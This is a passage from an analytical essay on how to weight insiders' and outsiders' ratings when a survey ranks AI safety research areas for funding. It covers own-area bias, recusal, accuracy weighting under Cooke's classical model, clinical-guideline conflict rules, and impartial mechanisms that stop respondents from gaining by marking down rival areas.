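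Since no target is clearly right, a survey team could choose one before seeing the ratings, then also publish the ranking under the others. The newborn health data suggest that this would often reassure a funder about the very top of a list but raise doubts about the rest. The five highest ideas in the combined ranking were all in the top 20 among researchers, non-researchers, scorers in richer countries and scorers in poorer ones. Only one of the next 15 ideas made all four lists.

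## Counting own-field ratings for more, or leaving them out

A survey team with ratings from both insiders and outsiders has to decide how much each group should count. Expertise weighting gives insiders more influence because they know more. Recusal gives them none, by leaving out each respondent's ratings of his or her own area. The two remedies pull in opposite directions, but both amount to choosing one number, w, the weight on insiders' average rating:

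score = w × insiders' mean + (1 − w) × outsiders' mean

Recusal sets w, the weight on insiders' ratings in an area's score, to 0. A plain average sets w to the share of the area's raters who are insiders. The 2025 AI safety survey asked people to rate only areas within their expertise, which put w close to 1.

### The weight with the smallest error

Suppose outsiders rate an area correctly on average, and insiders overrate it by b points, the own-area bias. Each group's average rating also contains random error, with variance (the square of the standard error) v1 for insiders and v0 for outsiders.

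The score inherits the insiders' bias and random error, both multiplied by w, and the outsiders' random error, multiplied by 1 − w. If the two groups' errors are independent, the expected squared error is:

expected squared error = w²(b² + v1) + (1 − w)²v0

Raising w increases the first term and shrinks the second. The total is smallest at:

w = v0 ÷ (b² + v1 + v0)

For example, suppose four insiders and 12 outsiders rate an area. The insiders know it well, so their ratings have a standard deviation of 0.6 points, compared with 1.2 for the outsiders. Then v1 is 0.36 ÷ 4 = 0.09 and v0 is 1.44 ÷ 12 = 0.12. If the insiders are half a point too generous, the best w is 0.12 ÷ 0.46, or 0.26, and the expected squared error is 0.089. The error would be 0.12 with recusal and 0.34 with only the insiders' ratings. If the insiders had no bias, the best w would be 0.57.

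So the insiders' ratings are useful despite their bias, and in this example giving them any weight below about 0.52 is more accurate than leaving them out. The plain average of all 16 people gives w = 0.25, which is almost ideal, but only because of the group sizes. With 100 insiders and 100 outsiders, a plain average would give w = 0.5, while the best w would be about 0.05. Averaging over a large survey removes most of the outsiders' random error but none of the insiders' bias, so including the insiders improves the result little.

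### If the outsiders are wrong

The formula assumes that outsiders are right on average and that the groups' errors are independent. If both groups have read the same misleading paper, for instance, their errors aren't independent, and averaging the ratings can't remove the error they share.

The assumption about outsiders matters more, because outsiders may undervalue an area they don't understand. The table keeps the same 16 raters and half-point gap between the groups, and changes only who is mistaken.

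| Who is mistaken | Best w | Error with recusal | Error with w = 0.5 | Error with insiders only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insiders, 0.5 too high | 0.26 | 0.120 | 0.115 | 0.340 |
| Insiders 0.25 too high, outsiders 0.25 too low | 0.53 | 0.183 | 0.053 | 0.153 |
| Outsiders, 0.5 too low | 0.80 | 0.370 | 0.115 | 0.090 |

The ratings would look the same in all three cases, so a funder can't tell from the survey which weight is best. Giving each group half the weight is a reasonable hedge here because its error never exceeds 0.115, while recusal and relying only on insiders can each produce large errors. In a much larger survey, recusal would clearly be the most accurate option in the first row but still the least accurate in the third.

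A funder who only needs to rank the areas can use the no-bias weight of 0.57 if insiders overrate every area by the same amount and w is the same for each. The bias then cancels out of the ranking, as it does with reweighting by area.

Choosing the best w separately for each area would undo this. Suppose a second area also has four insiders who rate it half a point too high, but only three outsiders rated it. Its v0 is 0.48, and the formula gives a w of 0.59. Bias then adds 0.29 points to its score and only 0.13 to the first area's, so the second area gains 0.16 points on the first because fewer outsiders rated it.

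### Weights from self-rated expertise and publications

The simplest way to weight ratings by expertise is to ask people how well they know each area and count their ratings in proportion to the answer. *Expert Status and Performance* reports that experts' ratings of their own expertise tended to agree with their colleagues' ratings of it, with correlations of 0.68, 0.68 and 0.85 in three workshops. Colleagues also tended to expect better performance from people with more years of experience. But these results show only that experts agree about who the experts are, and those experts' judgments could still be poor.

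Weighting ratings by self-rated expertise can enlarge own-area bias because people usually know their own area best. If the four insiders in the example rate their knowledge at 5 and the 12 outsiders rate theirs at 2, the insiders' share of the weight rises from 25% to 45%, and the bias in the area's score rises from 0.13 to 0.23 points. A respondent who wants to help his area can also make his generous rating count for more by claiming more expertise than he has.

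The effect of weighting ratings by self-reported expertise depends on whether people who claim more expertise give higher or lower scores. In Tichy's study of technology forecasts, people who rated their own knowledge highly were more optimistic, so this weighting would have raised the scores. Gallo and colleagues found that grant reviewers were harsher when they claimed more expertise, so the same weighting would have lowered the scores.

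*Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?* reports a more direct test, in which researchers estimated the chance that other laboratories could repeat published experiments. They put the chance at 75% or higher in 63% of their forecasts for experiments in areas where the study's organizers had identified them as experts, and in 51% of their forecasts for other experiments. Their forecasts were no more accurate in their own areas and may have been less accurate. The average Brier score, a measure of forecasting error, was 0.61 in their own areas and 0.52 elsewhere, though the difference could be due to chance. Giving these researchers extra weight in their own areas would have made the combined forecasts more optimistic but no more accurate.

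Acknowledging the limits of one's expertise may be a better sign of accuracy than confidence is. In *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups*, the more accurate forecasters were more likely to say that a claim was outside their expertise, so weighting forecasts by confidence would have reduced their influence. But people who rated themselves highly in statistics made somewhat better forecasts, so self-ratings may be more useful for general skills than for favorite subjects.

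Publications are harder to exaggerate, but the evidence that they identify good judges is mixed. The same replication study found no relationship between accuracy and publications, education or experience. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* found a modest relationship with publications among 76 people who answered questions about the Great Barrier Reef. The 54 who had published at least one paper or technical report were better calibrated than the 22 who had published none, meaning that how often their ranges contained the truth was closer to how often they said it would. People with the title Professor or Doctor did no better than people without those titles.

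Having published at all is a low bar, and someone with 100 papers doesn't necessarily deserve more weight than someone with ten. Franzoni and colleagues found that grant reviewers with papers in *Science* or *Nature* predicted results no better than other reviewers did. Weighting by publication count would also distort an AI safety survey, because someone who protects a company's models from theft may publish almost nothing, while someone who studies interpretability at a university may publish several papers a year. Counting only papers on the area being rated would give most of the weight to that area's insiders, much as self-ratings do.

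### Weights from past accuracy

An organizer can test experts to find out who judges well. Roger Cooke developed the best-known way of doing this, the classical model, in the 1980s. The organizer writes roughly a dozen calibration questions in the experts' field that the experts don't know the answers to. In one study on foodborne illness, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella in 2016 (the answer was 200).

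For each question, an expert gives a middle estimate and a range, with a 5% chance that the truth falls below the range and a 5% chance that it falls above. The organizer then computes two scores. Statistical accuracy measures how well the expert's stated probabilities match the true answers. An expert gets a very low score if the truth falls outside the range on six questions out of ten, when it should do so on about one. Informativeness is higher for narrower ranges, since anyone can include the true answer by giving a very wide range, such as "between zero and 11,277".

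An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, so experts need to do well on both to have much influence. The usual version also gives no weight to anyone whose statistical accuracy falls below a cutoff. The organizer then uses these weights to combine the experts' answers to the questions that matter.

Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, tested accuracy weighting on 49 studies with 530 experts and 580 calibration questions. They set the weights using about 80% of each study's questions and scored the combined forecast on the rest. Accuracy weights beat equal weights in 42 of the 49 studies. The accuracy-weighted forecasts were slightly less well calibrated but gave much narrower ranges.

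Weighting helps less when someone wants a single best estimate. It reduced the typical error by only about 12% compared with combining the experts' full ranges with equal weights. Simply averaging the experts' middle estimates produced errors typically 1.65 times as large as the classical model's, but most of that difference came from the classical model's use of full ranges, which an organizer can also combine with equal weights.

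Equal weights make the most sense if experts differ mainly by luck, so Cooke and colleagues also tested whether they do. They shuffled the answers to each question among a panel's members, giving each imaginary expert a random mix of real experts' answers. If luck explained the differences, the shuffled panels should have resembled the real ones. In 20 of the 49 studies, the real panel's average statistical accuracy was higher than in 95% of its shuffled versions. Luck alone would produce only two or three such studies.

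This is strong evidence that some experts are better than others at judging uncertainty. But Cooke and colleagues go too far in concluding that equal weights can't be as good as accuracy weights. Even if the differences between experts are real, a dozen questions could be too few to measure them well. In an ice-sheet study with 20 experts and 16 calibration questions, seven experts' weights ranged from 0 to 1 depending on which 13 of the questions were used to calculate them.

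Other research supports a cautious reading. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) criticizes an early test in which the classical model beat equal weights in 44 of 45 cases, because the test used the same questions and formula to set the weights and to judge the result. Newer tests judge the result on different questions. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) reports a simulation with eight experts and 20 calibration questions. The version of the model with a cutoff gave nearly all the weight to one or two experts and did little or no better than equal weights on new questions. Without the cutoff, accuracy weights reduced the error by 13 to 19%.

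### Why accuracy weights don't suit research priorities

The classical model can be used for questions whose answers won't be known soon, so the delay alone doesn't rule it out for research priorities. It has been used to estimate how much the ice sheets will raise sea level, with experts weighted by how well they answered other questions. But that rise can eventually be measured, while the importance of an AI safety area can't, because nobody can observe the harm that research prevented.

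The method suits tractability better if the organizers ask about it as a forecast with a set target, because they could then use earlier targets as calibration questions. AI also changes quickly enough that they could ask other calibration questions, such as how well the next models will do on a particular test.

The choice of questions could favor some specialists, though. If most questions concern language models' hacking abilities, specialists in cyber-capability evaluations will probably score best. Their ratings will then count for more in every area, including their own. Rudan's experiments with factual questions suggest that this advantage could be large. An organizer could draw the same number of questions from every area, but with 105 areas the test would be very long.

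Even a fair test of knowledge would miss a bias about values or importance. A researcher may know how often current interpretability methods fail and still think the world depends on improving them. Her knowledge would earn her ratings a high weight, which would also increase the effect of her attachment to the area on the ranking. If the cutoff left only one or two people with any weight, their specialties could decide which area came first.

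Cooke and colleagues distinguish their method sharply from expert surveys, and they discourage mailing a questionnaire to many experts and hoping that enough reply. They prefer interviews or supervised meetings, with an analyst who understands the mathematics. That would be a big commitment for a priority survey, though a small panel choosing among five or six areas could manage it.

### What existing recusal rules cover

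Conflict-of-interest rules in academic peer review mostly concern personal ties. *Manipulation and Peer Mechanisms* (Olckers and Walsh, 2022) describes reviewers listing their colleagues, co-authors and students so that organizers can avoid assigning them those people's work. A rule that also barred reviewers from judging work in their own subfield would exclude the people a funder most wants to ask. The NIH let reviewers judge applicants whose work they had cited, and Li found that ignoring such reviewers could slightly lower the quality of the research funded.

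*The vexing problem of guidelines and conflict of interest* (Guyatt, Akl and colleagues, 2010) proposed a policy for the American College of Chest Physicians' guidelines on preventing and treating blood clots. According to Science Codex's *Conflict of interest in the development of clinical guidelines*, the policy placed equal emphasis on intellectual and financial conflicts. The college put methodologists, who specialize in judging evidence, in charge of each chapter. Subject experts could contribute their knowledge, but the policy aimed to keep them out of the final decision on any recommendation where they had a serious conflict.

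This arrangement tries to keep the specialists' knowledge but remove their votes. In *Considering intellectual, in addition to financial, conflicts of interest proved important*, Akl, El-Hachem and colleagues sorted the panelists' conflicts into primary and secondary ones, and only the primary ones restricted a person's role. As their title indicates, looking only at money would have missed conflicts that mattered.

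Neumann, Akl and colleagues (2013), in *Low anonymous voting compliance with the novel policy*, found that panelists often failed to follow the policy when they voted anonymously. Akl, Karl and Guyatt (2012), in *Methodologists and context experts disagreed regarding managing conflicts of interest*, report that methodologists, whom such a policy puts in charge, disagreed about it with the context experts it restricts.

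Later guidelines have adopted similar rules. The *European Association of Endoscopic Surgery Clinical Practice Guideline Protocol*, written for a guideline on gallbladder inflammation, lets members with significant conflicts discuss the evidence as advisers but not discuss or vote on the final recommendations. In the *Esophageal cancer practice guidelines 2022 edited by the Japan esophageal society*, no one who wrote a paper used as evidence may vote at the consensus meeting.

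The Japanese rule would have disqualified many of the people invited to the 2025 AI safety survey, since the invitations went mainly to people who had written papers on the areas being rated. If experts had sat out the ratings of their own areas, most areas would have had hardly any ratings, because the survey had so few outsiders.

Medical panels also lose less by excluding their specialists' votes, because a methodologist who has never treated a blood clot can read the clinical trials and judge how strong they are. Outsiders to an area of AI safety have little to go on, since they have no trials of whether work in that area prevents disasters. In the formula, this gives them a large v0, which makes recusal more harmful.

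If a survey team wants recusal, the chest physicians' experience suggests it shouldn't rely on anonymous respondents to recuse themselves. The team could record each person's main area, collect all the ratings, and drop the own-area ones during the analysis. It could then publish the ranking with and without those ratings, which would be impossible if it had never asked insiders about their own areas.

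### Marking down the competition

Under recusal, respondents can still help their own area by giving rival areas low ratings. Suppose 100 people rate the areas, with 20 of them working in area A and five in area B. Recusal removes the 20 people's ratings of A, but they are still 20 of the 95 outsiders who rate B. If each takes a point off B, its average falls by 0.21 points. Without recusal, they could have raised A's average by 0.20 points by each adding a point to A, so they can gain about as much on B this way. The five people in B can do the same to A, but they would lower its average by only 0.06 points.

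Excluding experts' ratings of their own specialties leaves in their ratings of other areas. An expert who underrates those areas still helps their own specialty rank higher, even if the ratings are sincere.

People mark down competitors when a prize depends on it. Olckers and Walsh describe a field study in which employees gave lower grades to coworkers who were eligible for the same promotion and tended to inflate the grades of those who weren't. In a laboratory experiment, participants prepared letters for mailing, then counted one another's letters and rated their quality. When these reports decided who got a bonus, participants undercounted a little, but they relied more on lowering the quality ratings, where cheating was less obvious. Ratings of a research area's importance are like those quality ratings, because nobody could prove that a low one was insincere.

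How a funder divides the money also makes a difference. In an experiment with an art competition, participants gave direct competitors lower scores when winners shared the prize, but scored competitors and others alike when every winner got the same prize and the number of winners was unlimited. A funder who announces that the top three areas will split a fixed budget therefore gives respondents a stronger motive to mark down rivals than one who says any good area may apply.

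Effective sabotage also takes some skill. When researchers encouraged students to manipulate their rankings in another experiment, many reversed their honest order, which didn't help them. They should have put their closest competitors last, but most did this only after practice. A respondent to a survey of 105 areas would have trouble guessing which areas were close competitors, though it would be obvious if the list had only a few areas.

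Recusal can produce a wrong order even when everyone is honest, because some people rate more strictly than others. Suppose a generous interpretability researcher rates her own area 5 and hardware security 4, while a strict hardware security specialist rates interpretability 3 and his own area 2. Both think interpretability is better. Recusal leaves interpretability with only his 3 and hardware security with only her 4, so hardware security ranks first. Olckers and Walsh credit this observation to Ng and Sun. A survey team can mostly avoid the problem by having each person rate several outside areas and adjusting for strictness before dropping own-field ratings.

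### Rules that remove the incentive

Economists and computer scientists have designed impartial mechanisms, in which a person's report cannot affect their own outcome, so they gain nothing by marking down a rival. Geoffroy de Clippel, Hervé Moulin and Nicolaus Tideman published an early one in 2008 for dividing a sum of money among people who judge one another's contributions. The website Spliddit later used it to divide credit for joint projects.

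A small example shows how such a rule can work. A funder has $12 million for areas A, B and C, and asks one representative of each how the other two compare. All three believe that A deserves twice as much as B or C. The funder then works out each area's share from the other two representatives' answers:

- B's representative says that A deserves twice as much as C, and C's says that A deserves twice as much as B. For every dollar A gets, B and C should therefore get 50 cents each, so A gets half the money, or $6 million.
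- A's representative says that B and C deserve the same. Combining this with the answer about A and B from C's representative gives B a quarter, or $3 million. In the same way, C gets $3 million.

Now suppose C's representative marks A down and claims that A and B deserve equal shares. A's share falls to $4.8 million and B's rises to $4 million, but C still gets $3 million because its share doesn't depend on that answer. The shares add up to $11.8 million. The funder has to keep the remaining $200,000 or give it to someone else, since dividing it among the three areas could reward one of them for the disagreement.

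A simpler rule would give each representative $4 million to divide between the other two areas. This rule is also impartial, but it can divide the money wrongly even when everyone is honest. Area A would get $5.33 million instead of $6 million, because its own representative can't give it any money. *Learning in teams* (2019) criticizes this rule, which is popular for grading group projects, for the same inaccuracy.

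A funder who wants to pick a few areas instead of dividing money among all of them could use a method from *Sum of Us* (Alon, Fischer and colleagues, 2009). It splits the candidates into groups at random and chooses a fixed number of winners from each group, counting only votes from the other groups. Candidates can't improve their chances by changing their votes, because their votes don't count within their own group. *Sum of Us* proves that with two groups, the winners get, on average, at least a quarter as many votes as the most popular candidates would have. The loss shrinks toward zero as the number of winners grows, if the organizers choose the number of groups well.

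### Whether impartial rules fit areas with many insiders

These methods assume that each candidate is one person who cares only about winning, but a research area may have hundreds of people who all want it to win. A survey team can deal with this in the random split by assigning whole areas to groups. If interpretability is in the first group, everyone who works on it rates only areas in the second. They can't affect whether interpretability beats the other areas in its group, no matter how many of them there are or how closely they cooperate.

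Splitting the list at random does little harm when there are many winners. Suppose a funder wants the best ten of 76 areas, splits the list into random halves and takes five from each. The real top ten will seldom divide evenly, so on average about one of them will lose its place to a weaker area from the other half. This loss looks tolerable, since changing a single rating moved areas near the top of the 2025 ranking by several places. The funder would still have to explain to researchers in the excluded area that it lost because of a random draw.

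Splitting the areas into halves works less well for people who work in more than one area. If someone's two areas fall in different halves, which happens slightly more than half the time, they can help either one by rating its competitors lower, so the team would have to leave out their ratings. The experts in Saeri and colleagues' study of AI risks claimed expertise in an average of more than eight of the 24 risks. The chance that eight particular risks would all fall in the same half is about 1 in 740, so the team would lose nearly everyone. Counting only each person's main area would keep them in the survey but wouldn't stop them from favoring their other areas.

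Like recusal, impartial rules set w to 0, so they lose what insiders know. They also don't ensure that people rate carefully. Olckers and Walsh point out that under such a rule, people who care only about their own outcome have no reason to lie, but also no reason to tell the truth. A specialist with nothing at stake in the other half of the list might rush through it.

Alliances between areas are even harder to prevent. Alon and colleagues proved that if a method must stop even two candidates from helping each other, it can do hardly any better than choosing winners at random. In a survey, interpretability researchers could rate cyber-capability evaluations highly in return for the same favor. Anonymous respondents at different institutions would struggle to arrange and enforce such a deal. Colleagues at one company might not need a deal, because they may already want both their teams to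 get funding.
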